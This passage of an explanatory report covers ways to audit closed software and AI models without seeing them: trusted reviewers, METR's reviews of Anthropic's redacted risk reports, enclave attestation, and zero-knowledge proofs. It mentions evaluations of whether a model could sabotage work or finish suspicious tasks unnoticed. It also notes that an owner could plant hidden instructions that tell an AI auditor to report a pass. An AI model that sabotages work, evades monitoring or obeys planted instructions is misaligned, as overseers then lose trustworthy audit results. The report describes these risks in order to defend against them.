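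- **Who could cut the inspectors' pay, staff or access?** Where the owner pays, someone else should check for late deliveries, reduced budgets and expired permissions.
- **Who saw the findings first, and who could change them?** The relying party should learn of a serious flaw even if the owner disputes it.
- **How many flaws did they probably miss?** Two inspectors can work separately and compare lists. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the second found half of the first one's flaws. If that inspector also found about half of all the flaws, there are about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to see.
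- **Has the product changed since?** A new processor, compiler or supplier can make an old inspection irrelevant even if the maker has not changed the source code.

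## Relying on a reviewer who is allowed to look

A power company in Brazil cannot easily have its own engineer read the source code of the drone's navigation unit, because the supplier would need a licence to show it. A US laboratory could read the code and tell the company whether the unit keeps to its 3-metre limit. One review could serve all customers, so fewer people would see the code, but a mistake by the laboratory would affect every customer. Regulators of medicines, aircraft, smart cards and vehicles have relied on such reviewers for years, and their rules differ on what the reviewer passes on.

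### Master files for medicines

A company that makes tablets often buys the active ingredient from a supplier who won't reveal how to make it. In the United States, the supplier can send the details directly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a drug master file. Johnson (2026), an FDA supervisor, describes the file as a confidential, optional submission of information such as manufacturing processes and facilities. FDA staff cannot consult the file until the supplier sends a letter of authorization, which lets a named customer refer to it.

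The customer cites the supplier's master file in its own application but never reads it. If FDA's reviewers find a fault, they send the details to the supplier and tell the customer only the general subject. According to FDA's guideline, the agency does not approve or disapprove a master file, and reviews its technical contents only in connection with an application. The finding therefore applies only to the medicine in that application, and an ingredient pure enough for a tablet may not be pure enough for an injection.

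The template in FDA's *Letter of Authorization* commits the supplier to telling both FDA and the customer when it changes the file. European regulators go further and split the file into an open part, which gives the customer enough information to take responsibility for the finished medicine, and a restricted part, which only the regulator receives.

### Reusable software for aircraft

Several avionics makers may build the same operating system or software library into their products. Under *Reusable Software Components* (2004), Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance that is still listed as active, the supplier can have the FAA examine the component once, as part of certifying a product that uses it. The FAA then writes the supplier an acceptance letter. Later customers can use the component without another FAA review of its data, as long as it is unchanged, they stay within the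 letter's limits, and no new safety concern arises. The chart company Jeppesen (2009) received the second such letter, for software that puts electronic charts into navigation systems.

These customers learn much more than a tablet maker does. The supplier writes a data sheet that summarises the component's functions, limitations, assumptions, configuration and known unsolved problems. For each objective in the aviation software standard, the supplier also states whether it claims full, partial or no credit, and what work remains for the customer. The supplier can keep the source code in escrow, where the customer can consult it without receiving a copy. The FAA must be able to inspect everything, regardless of the contracts between the companies.

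Much of the guidance deals with changes in the component's surroundings. If the supplier assumed a particular compiler and a customer uses another, the customer loses the credit that depended on that assumption. The FAA stresses in the letter that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other, so each customer has to check timing, memory use and the supplier's assumptions in its own system. Customers also report faults in service to the supplier and the FAA. The supplier keeps a list of everyone who uses the component, which makes it possible to warn the others.

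### Composite certification of smart cards

A bank card usually combines one company's chip with another's software. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, a laboratory examines the chip first. It sees the design and attacks the hardware, for example by measuring power consumption for clues to a secret key or by disturbing a calculation with a laser. The full report stays confidential, but the laboratory writes a limited version for whoever evaluates the finished card. This version describes the attacks the laboratory tried, how well the chip resisted them and what protection the chip needs from the software.

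The software's developer does not need this report and works from the chip maker's user guidance. The second laboratory checks that the software follows that guidance, for example by performing a sensitive calculation twice and comparing the results. It then attacks the complete card. Because attackers keep improving their methods, certifiers normally expect the chip's results to be no more than 18 months old. After that, the first laboratory has to look at the chip again.

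### Two-part documentation for vehicles

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, requires manufacturers to divide their documents into two sets. The manufacturer gives the approval authority, or a testing organisation that works for it, a formal package describing the system and its safety concept. The manufacturer keeps the second set, which contains confidential material and analysis, on its own premises, opens it to inspectors during the assessment, and preserves it for ten years after production ends.

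Other countries that apply the regulation accept the resulting approval under a 1958 UN agreement, without seeing the confidential documents. Of the four arrangements, this one goes furthest in letting one reviewer's conclusion replace everyone else's examination, and it gives the importing country the least information about what the inspectors read. Under the smart-card rules, by contrast, the second laboratory knows which attacks the first one tried and can concentrate on the others.

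### Reviews of redacted AI safety reports

AI companies have begun to ask outside reviewers the narrower question of whether the passages removed from a published safety report matter. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done most of this work in public. METR (2025) read both the full and redacted drafts of a pilot report by Anthropic and found the redactions justified.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the five redactions by how much Anthropic removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the removals balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The reviewers concluded that publishing any of the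 five passages would do Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding, although part of one could have been published with little harm.

These tests cover only what a company wrote and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not review whether the answers belonged in the report. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on whether the model could complete suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems. Anthropic's next report, on AI automating research, contained no specific redactions but relied on non-public evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not assess whether Anthropic should have included it.

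Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why a reviewer should compare the public and private texts closely. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but it gave readers a poor idea of how close the figure was to two.

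On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. They also found that the public report understated the overall acceleration of AI development, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

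Readers cannot check most of this evidence, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. In METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the reviewers could state that, except where noted, none of the four participating companies had redacted anything important to their conclusions. In November they instead listed the kinds of evidence they could and could not discuss. They added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have reached a different view.

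Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drove the speedup would be commercially damaging and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence could increase the danger that METR was assessing. But that is a reason to show the evidence in confidence to a second reviewer, who could check METR's work without informing competitors.

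### What the reader has to trust

Readers who rely on METR's conclusion have to trust METR's competence, because nobody outside can repeat the analysis. Its published criticisms give some evidence of that competence. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR instead relied partly on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. The Frontier Model Forum points out that assessors' results are hard to compare because they have no common technical standards, and that reviewing test methods on paper cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests.

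The reader also has to trust that the reviewer is free to disagree. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models, let it use them for free, and can choose a more agreeable reviewer next time. METR still published its criticism of the August report while Anthropic was preparing to go public, which is better evidence of its independence than a formal declaration.

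In early 2026 Anthropic could veto METR's whole review, although it required only one minor point to be reworded. By October it had given up that veto, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and METR can challenge them publicly. Reviewers at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need its permission to publish.

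OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

Readers can easily overlook the scope of a reassuring conclusion. Even METR's embedded staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed the assumptions under which its conclusion would also apply to later models, much as an aircraft supplier does in a data sheet. METR wanted to add the assumption that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because a developer with weaker safeguards might give the model more chances to do harm. Anyone who applies the conclusion to a new model has to check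 that these assumptions still hold.

A reviewer who holds several companies' secrets is also a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that staff had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. To limit the damage from a leak, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codename.

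### A laboratory's data sheet for the navigation unit

Suppose the navigation unit's supplier lets a US laboratory read the source code and test the unit. The laboratory holds export licences for the foreign engineers on its staff who need them. It cannot send the code to the drone's auditor, so it writes a data sheet that describes how the unit behaves but not how it works.

| Subject | Laboratory's finding | What the drone's auditor does |
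|---|---|---|
| Version | Firmware with a listed digest, on a listed processor | Compares the digest with that of a unit bought from a dealer |
| Accuracy | Within 3 metres with a clear view of the sky | Uses the figure in the contracts for the planner and the monitor |
| Lost signal | Repeats the last position for 2 seconds, then reports a fault | Recalculates when the monitor must step in |
| False satellite signals | Does not detect them | Keeps the shared fault in the failure arithmetic |
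| Outside the review | A signal-processing library from another company | Asks the library's owner for evidence, or reports the gap |

The laboratory may have done the review for an earlier customer, whose survey cart moves at 1 metre per second. Two seconds without a signal add at most 2 metres of error, which that customer found acceptable. The drone covers 24 metres in two seconds, so its monitor would have to intervene 51 metres from a no-fly zone instead of 27. If the supplier changed the firmware to report a lost signal immediately, the drone could brake sooner and 27 metres would still be enough.

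The laboratory made no mistake and the firmware is identical in both products, but the vehicles travel at different speeds. Such differences are why the FAA makes every new customer recheck the assumptions. A one-line certificate that the unit was "accurate to 3 metres" would have hidden the problem, and the auditor could not have found it by reading the code.

The data sheet reveals that false signals can mislead the unit, so the laboratory should send the sheet only to the drone's maker and auditor, as a laboratory that tests chips does with its limited reports. The auditor then has to decide how to describe a part that someone else examined.

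### Reviewers who share their government's interests

The Brazilian power company may object that a US laboratory answers to US law and may share its government's interests. This worry has a precedent. In 2006 the US standards institute NIST published a standard that included a random number generator promoted by the National Security Agency (NSA). Researchers showed the following year that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from leaked documents, that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard. NIST advised against using the generator that month and later withdrew it. Meanwhile, accredited laboratories had validated products containing the generator, correctly confirming that they followed the flawed standard.

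Commercial interests can have a similar effect. National authorities in Europe approved Volkswagen's diesel cars, and other EU countries accepted those approvals. Critics argued that the authorities were reluctant to confront important domestic employers.

The objection is strongest for hidden functions that a government might want. A US laboratory has little reason to exaggerate the unit's accuracy in ordinary flight, and the power company can measure that itself by flying past surveyed points. But the company could not discover through test flights whether somebody could disable the unit remotely during a diplomatic dispute, and the laboratory's government might have a reason to keep that ability secret.

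Governments have tried several remedies:

- **Checking each other's reviewers.** Countries in the Common Criteria arrangement periodically assess one another's certification bodies. The United States and the EU did something similar before accepting each other's inspections of medicine factories. FDA began accepting the work of eight European inspectorates in 2017, and took until 2019 to finish assessing all 28.
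- **Limiting what they accept.** The worldwide Common Criteria arrangement generally covers only the lower levels of scrutiny, which leaves out most of the work on a bank card's chip. A member can also refuse a certificate if the product will protect classified information.
- **Testing again at a higher level.** Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself, and can fine a maker up to €30,000 for each one that breaks the rules.

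Governments have no comparable treaty for tests of AI models. Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, laboratories from outside the EU can assess some high-risk systems, but only if their country has an agreement with the EU. In 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean AI institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models together and found that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results. So before one government accepts another's score, their institutes would have to agree on the method as well as trust each other's staff. A government also cannot count on repeating the tests itself, because it may lose access to the model, as the UK institute did with Mythos 5.1.

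An independent nonprofit can work for several governments at once. METR, for example, has a partnership with the UK institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. That makes it less likely to favour one government, but METR is based in California, so US export law still governs what it may share with either.

For the drone, the supplier could apply for a licence to let one Brazilian specialist read the part of the firmware that receives outside commands. This would expose less than sending the code to Brazil, and the specialist could look for a remote shutdown that the US laboratory might have a reason not to report. If the US government refused the licence, the power company could take its accuracy figures from the US laboratory and buy a backup positioning system from another country.

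## Running the audit inside protected hardware

A reviewer who reads a closed component can remember what it contains, and may answer to a government. The drone's maker can avoid these risks by having a program examine the component instead. The maker loads the route planner into a computer that neither side can look into, the auditor loads the tests, and both receive only the result. The computer needs a trusted execution environment (often called an enclave), a protected area of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. This also solves much of the mutual privacy problem, because the maker never sees the auditor's test scenarios.

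### How an enclave runs an audit

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how processors from Intel and AMD do this. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. An audit of the route planner would then run as follows:

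1. An operator starts the enclave on a server. The chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The operator can switch the enclave off but cannot read its contents.
2. The chip computes a digest of the first layer of software. Each layer then computes the digest of the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the audit program.
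3. The enclave generates a fresh pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The chip signs a report containing the public key, the digests, and a random number that the maker or the auditor has just sent.
4. The maker and the auditor each check the signature and compare the digests with those of the software they agreed to run. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
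5. Each side encrypts its material so that only this enclave can decrypt it. The maker sends the planner, and the auditor sends the test scenarios.
6. The enclave runs the tests. The chip signs a second report, which ties the result to the digests of the planner and the tests. The enclave then shuts down, and the chip destroys the memory key.

These steps don't protect the planner from the software inside the enclave, since an audit program that copied the planner to a rival would still produce a valid report. Both sides therefore need to read the program's code, or trust somebody who has, and rebuild it to confirm that the digest matches that code. The operating system also needs to be unusually restricted, with no remote login and tight limits on outgoing messages.

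Sometimes the code that runs a model or scores its answers is secret. Trask and colleagues suggest that its owner black out the sensitive parts and have the enclave confirm that those parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot leak the test questions, even without knowing what it computes.

### Three protocols for an AI model

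Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned this procedure into a design for AI models. It has three protocols, each of which runs in its own enclave:

- **Preparation.** The developer sends its model in encrypted form. The enclave makes a smaller version by storing each weight in fewer bits, returns it encrypted, and publishes a certificate linking the digests of the two versions.
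- **Audit.** The developer sends the smaller model, and the auditor sends test code and data. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off area from which the code cannot interfere with anything else. It publishes one overall result in a public log, with a certificate naming the model and the tests by their digests.
- **Use.** Another enclave fetches the certificates from the log and loads the model, stopping if the digest is wrong. A customer sends an encrypted question and receives an answer with a signed record of the model, the question, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is harmful, the customer can show the record to a regulator.

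The preparation protocol is optional. Its certificate shows that the developer derived the small model from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. A customer who relies on the small model's audit when using the large one has to assume that they do.

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a graphics chip. They ran Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, cut from 16 bits per weight to 4, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries of news articles and chat messages meant to provoke toxic answers. They repeated the tests on the same type of processor without an enclave, and on a graphics chip with the 16-bit model.

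| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Speed, in tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave and the ordinary processor ran the same small model, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences between their scores to random variation in the answers. The larger gap to the graphics chip comes from the cut in numerical precision and from different settings. The toxicity scores of 2.4% and 2.6% hardly distinguish the systems, because they represent 12 and 13 toxic answers out of 500. With 12 such answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 4%. The certificate guarantees that the enclave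 obtained the score, but it doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

By these figures the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor, both unprotected. The enclave slightly more than doubles the cost of using the ordinary processor. Most of the rest comes from doing without a graphics chip. At 1.84 tokens per second, the model takes 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, compared with about 8 minutes on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a production version on protected graphics chips might reduce the overhead to 5 times.

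### Linking a build to an audit

A certificate that identifies a file by its digest is enough for model weights, because the audited file is also the file that runs. With ordinary software such as the planner, a code scanner examines the source code, but the drone runs a compiled program with a different digest. Attestation gives the power company only the compiled program's digest, which, as Imamura notes, does not show what a closed program does.

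Imamura's remedy combines two enclaves, one that compiles the source code and one that audits it. The first uses the technique from *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Mayrhofer et al., 2025). It downloads the source code and records its digest before doing anything else. It then compiles the code in a sandbox, because build scripts are programs and could tamper with the record. The hardware signs the digests of the enclave's software, the source code and the finished program.

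Hugenroth and colleagues wanted to stop attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds in 2020, when intruders altered its build server to add malicious code to updates while the source code stayed clean. The paper's prototype compiled the Linux kernel and Clang, a large compiler, without changes to either. It took 42 seconds to start and made builds take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a stricter sandbox. The certificate covers the particular build that produced the shipped program, so nobody has to repeat the build. This avoids the problem that delayed Huawei's inspectors for years, when the same source code did not produce the same program twice.

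A customer also needs a way to check the build enclave's own software. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe a tool from their company, Confidential.ai, whose image anyone can rebuild from public source code and compare by digest. Only the build enclave therefore has to be reproducible, not the product it compiles. The tool can also receive the product's source code encrypted, so the server's operator never reads it. Arko and Asad stress that their certificates show where a program came from, not whether its source code is safe.

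To provide evidence about safety, the second enclave computes the digest of the same source code, runs the audit tools, and signs their verdicts together with the digest and the audit settings. The source digest appears in both certificates, which links the audit to the compiled program.

### The chain for the route planner

Suppose the planner's digests have two digits, like the toy digest of its settings file. The source code has digest 58, the build settings 17, and the compiled program 42. The power company receives three signed statements:

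| Signed statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Build certificate | Source 58, compiled with build settings 17, gives program 42 |
| Audit certificate | Source 58, with build settings 17, headed for a no-fly zone on 0 of 300 simulated flights |
| The drone's attestation | Program 42 is running |

The company rebuilds the two enclaves' open-source software, checks that its digests match those in the certificates, and checks the chip maker's signatures. It then confirms that both certificates list source 58 and build settings 17, and that the program on the drone is the one in the build certificate. The company now knows, without having seen the code or the program, that its drone runs a program compiled from source code that passed 300 simulated flights.

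The same comparison exposes a maker who mixes certificates:

| What the maker does | What the company sees |
|---|---|
| Audits a cautious version of the source code and ships another | Source 61 in the audit certificate, 58 in the build certificate |
| Switches on an extra route check for the audit and leaves it out of the product | Build settings 23 in one certificate, 17 in the other |
| Installs an uncertified program on the drone | The drone attests 77, but the build certificate names 42 |
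| Alters the audit program so that every planner passes | The audit enclave's digest does not match the public release |

The chain does not cover files that the program loads while it runs. If someone cuts the planned clearance in the settings file from 7 metres to 2, the program's digest is still 42 and every check passes. Imamura gives the same warning about software libraries installed on the machine. The flaw a researcher found in Apple's Private Cloud Compute also involved files outside the attestation. The drone therefore also has to attest the digest of its settings file.

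Imamura has built only a small part of this design. The prototype takes a Python script, checks its syntax, runs only one security scanner (Bandit) inside an Intel enclave, and signs the findings together with the script's digest. It generates certificates, but it does not build the program or perform the customer's checks. Bandit looks for common security mistakes in code, so it could not test whether a planner avoids no-fly zones.

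An AI model with closed weights needs a shorter chain of attestations because weights don't need to be compiled. An enclave with a graphics chip runs a benchmark and signs the score together with a digest of the weights. When the model is in use, an open-source server computes the digest of the weights it loads and includes it in its attestation. The customer can trust that digest because anyone can read the server's code. Imamura sketches this arrangement but has not built it.

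### Questions that need judgement

A scanner applies fixed rules, but an auditor may want to ask whether the planner checks every route against the current map of zones. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes putting an AI auditor inside the enclave. The AI searches the private files and may answer each question only with true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most 2 bits of information, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits.

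The AI auditor's yes-or-no answers reveal far too little to copy a program or a 256-bit key, but they could expose a small secret. The drone's settings file had about 3.6 million plausible combinations, and 22 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right one. The maker should keep the settings file out of the AI auditor's reach or allow fewer questions.

Rowstron tried the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. A second AI system, outside the enclave, read each paper and questioned the AI auditor. When Rowstron gave this second system the wrong paper, it correctly concluded in all 21 cases that the code did not implement the paper and had not produced the paper's results. On three more subjective questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, 18 of 63 answers differed between the runs with the right and wrong papers,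 although the code was identical.

The experiment only imitated an enclave, and the AI auditor relied on a Google model running elsewhere, so Google could have seen the code the AI auditor read. The code's owner could also hide instructions in it telling the AI auditor to report a pass. Rowstron's design cannot prevent this, but it leaves a signed record of every file the AI auditor read, which could serve as evidence in court.

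### Pilots with real developers

OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops PySyft, software that lets two organisations agree on a computation over their data without showing it to each other. In 2024 it tested PySyft with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute, in a protected NVIDIA H100 graphics chip on Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's own, and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's secret questions. Each side also supplied an invented version of its material, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real material. Both sides then read and approved the code.

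With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial used public material and let the researcher see the model's architecture, so it tested the procedure more than how well it kept secrets.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model from the previous year. AVERI, an American research institute for AI auditing, tested it with prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*,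 the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

The technical paper, *Double Blind Evals*, acknowledges several gaps. Google found it too laborious to rewrite the model's software using only open-source functions, so AVERI agreed to a test in which some of the code was closed to inspection. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's build exactly, because Google's private signing keys are among its inputs. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

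According to the paper, an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude against them. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer under test, so AVERI and the Singapore institute had to trust it more than the design intends. They still had much stronger protection than a promise not to keep logs. The US government is exploring the same approach. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data.

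### What graphics chips allow in 2026

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that confidential evaluations had to become significantly more efficient before they could handle frontier models. Five months later, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reported a test by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters and is 93 times the size of the model in *Attestable Audits*. The test ran on eight protected NVIDIA H200 chips rented from Tinfoil, the company that published the report.

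In ordinary use, hardware protection slows a model of this kind by about 5 to 7%, far less than Schnabl and colleagues had guessed. Pour Demain also wanted white-box access, so it attached a tool from the UK institute that copies out the model's internal activity. With the tool running, the slowdown from protection was 33 to 38%.

The processor normally records the sequence of operations for one token and has the graphics chip replay it with a single instruction. The white-box tool has to interrupt this sequence, so the processor must send every operation separately. In a protected system the two chips encrypt their traffic, and each extra message adds to the delay. In one set of timings without protection, switching off the recording made the model 3.6 times slower, from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds. The tool therefore slows an audit more than the encryption does. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect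 that switching off the recording only for the layers under study would avoid some of the slowdown.

The largest models have trillions of parameters and will need protected clusters of many machines. According to the 2024 trial's write-up, the timing of messages between chips in such a cluster could reveal details of the model. Pour Demain's result is good evidence that one machine can support a white-box audit of a large model, but it does not extend to those clusters.

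### Trust in the chip maker

Anyone who accepts an enclave's certificate is trusting the hardware maker, which holds the keys used to certify its chips and writes firmware that outsiders cannot rebuild. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud provider cannot alter it to spy on one of them. Their argument does not cover a government with influence over the chip maker, and the Brazilian power company's worry about an American laboratory applies to an American chip as well.

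Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, which makes certificates harder to forge but secrets easier to steal. Suppose each of two platforms independently has a 5% chance of being broken. Forging matching certificates requires breaking both, a 0.25% chance, while stealing the model requires breaking either one, a chance of nearly 10%. Using two platforms therefore suits the drone's flight software, which is already public, better than its route planner.

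IFP, a US think tank, has proposed reducing this dependence through a three-year programme of about $30 million to develop a verification processor for AI chips. The processor would have an openly published design and an enclosure that wipes its secrets if someone tampers with it.

### Who should host the enclave

Cheap physical attacks have extracted signing keys from current protected hardware, and whoever holds such a key can forge certificates. Imamura therefore recommends that the machine be hosted by a neutral third party with no reason to cheat. A large cloud provider usually qualifies, because it keeps its machines in guarded buildings and has no stake in the audit. The drone's maker should not host the machine in its own office, and neither should the auditor, who might want to see the planner.

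Export law also affects where to host the enclave. The navigation unit's supplier could load its firmware into an enclave in the United States and let the engineer in Brazil send tests and receive verdicts. The engineer would not see or possess the firmware, so the arrangement resembles the remote use of software that BIS considered in its advisory opinions. If the enclave were in Brazil, the supplier would be sending controlled firmware abroad, and the exclusion for encrypted data might not apply once the enclave decrypted it. A US host is safer, but the supplier should still check that the verdicts reveal no controlled technology.

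### Withheld and expired certificates

An owner can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, each with a genuine certificate. For example, it could run ten code scanners and present the certificate from the one that found nothing, or repeat the same randomised test until a poor planner happened to pass.

Imamura advises the customer to specify the audit in advance instead of accepting whatever certificates the owner presents. The power company can go further by asking for the source digest before choosing the random seed, the number that determines the weather and the jobs in the simulated flights. Repeating the audit with the same seed gives the same result, provided the simulator is deterministic, and changing the code changes the digest.

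Certificates can also become invalid when a chip maker fixes a security flaw in its firmware. The maker revokes the old version, and certificates issued under it no longer pass the check. The owner then has to rerun the audit on updated hardware. For the planner, this means 300 simulated flights of 20 minutes each, or about four days on one simulator running continuously.

The build certificate can cause more trouble. If recompiling source 58 produces a program with digest 45 instead of 42, every drone in service is running a program without a valid certificate, and the maker has to install the new program on each of them. A reproducible build would give 42 again, and the maker would need to replace only the certificate.

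## Proving a result by cryptography or recomputation

An enclave's certificate is of little use to anyone who distrusts the chip maker, and rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's chip makers. The owner of a closed component can instead give a mathematical proof of a test result, which anyone can check on their own computer. Another option is to re-run the owner's computations on a guarded cluster and compare the results. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full cryptographic proof for occasional audits in which the parties will trust nothing else. Parties that trust the chip maker can use protected hardware, which takes far less computation.

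### How an owner proves a test score

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. To prove a model's score on a test, the owner publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them, much as a digest does. The owner then runs the test and computes a proof that the committed weights produced that score. Anyone with the commitment, the test and the proof can check the claim.

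A toy model with two secret weights, 3 and 5, shows how an auditor can check arithmetic on numbers they cannot see. The model multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 5, then adds the results. To commit to the weights, the owner raises 2 to the power of each and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101, which gives 8 and 32. The auditor asks for the output on the inputs 4 and 2, and the owner answers 22. The auditor then raises 8 to the power 4 and 32 to the power 2, multiplies the results and divides by 101, which leaves a remainder of 77. Raising 2 to the power 22 also leaves 77, so the answer is right. An answer of 25 would have left 10 and failed the check.

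The check works because multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so the auditor can repeat the model's arithmetic on the commitments. With numbers this small, anyone could work back from 8 to 3. Real systems that use this method use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to reverse the calculation. They also mix in random values so that an outsider cannot find a small weight by testing guesses.

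Real models also divide, round and apply curved functions, so the owner turns these steps into conditions on whole numbers. To prove that 17 divided by 5 rounds down to 3, the owner shows that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder, 2, is less than 5. For a curved function, the owner shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The proof system then multiplies the conditions by random numbers and adds them up, so that if any condition is false, the total will almost certainly be wrong. It derives the random numbers from a digest of the owner's commitments, so the owner can't plan errors that cancel out.

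Proving a result cryptographically takes much more computation than running the model, because the owner has to commit to every intermediate value. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters, that means about 600 billion numbers, according to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

### From small models to large ones

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, in which a developer publishes commitments to the training data and the finished weights, with a proof that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for a calculation on the data or the model, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. Checking a training set of 1,020 flower pictures for images resembling a copyright holder's cost $108. Auditing a small film recommender, which involved training it twice to see how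 changed inputs affected it, cost $8,456. ZKAudit hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture, and it does not protect against earlier tampering with the training data.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied proofs to benchmark scores. The developer proves that the model produced each answer, and can combine these proofs into one that shows the public the score but not the answers. Proving one step of text generation took 46 minutes for a language model with only 250,000 parameters.

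Later systems handle far larger models. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes zkLLM, which was the first to prove a model with 13 billion parameters, and zkPyTorch, which converts models written with a common programming tool. In November 2026 Solberg published Sable, and Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. FlashProve's test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them per token. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

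| System | Parameters in the model | Time to prove 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 32 days |
| zkPyTorch | 8 billion | 42 hours |
| VerInf | 400 billion | 14 hours |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 7 minutes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 23 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 9 seconds |

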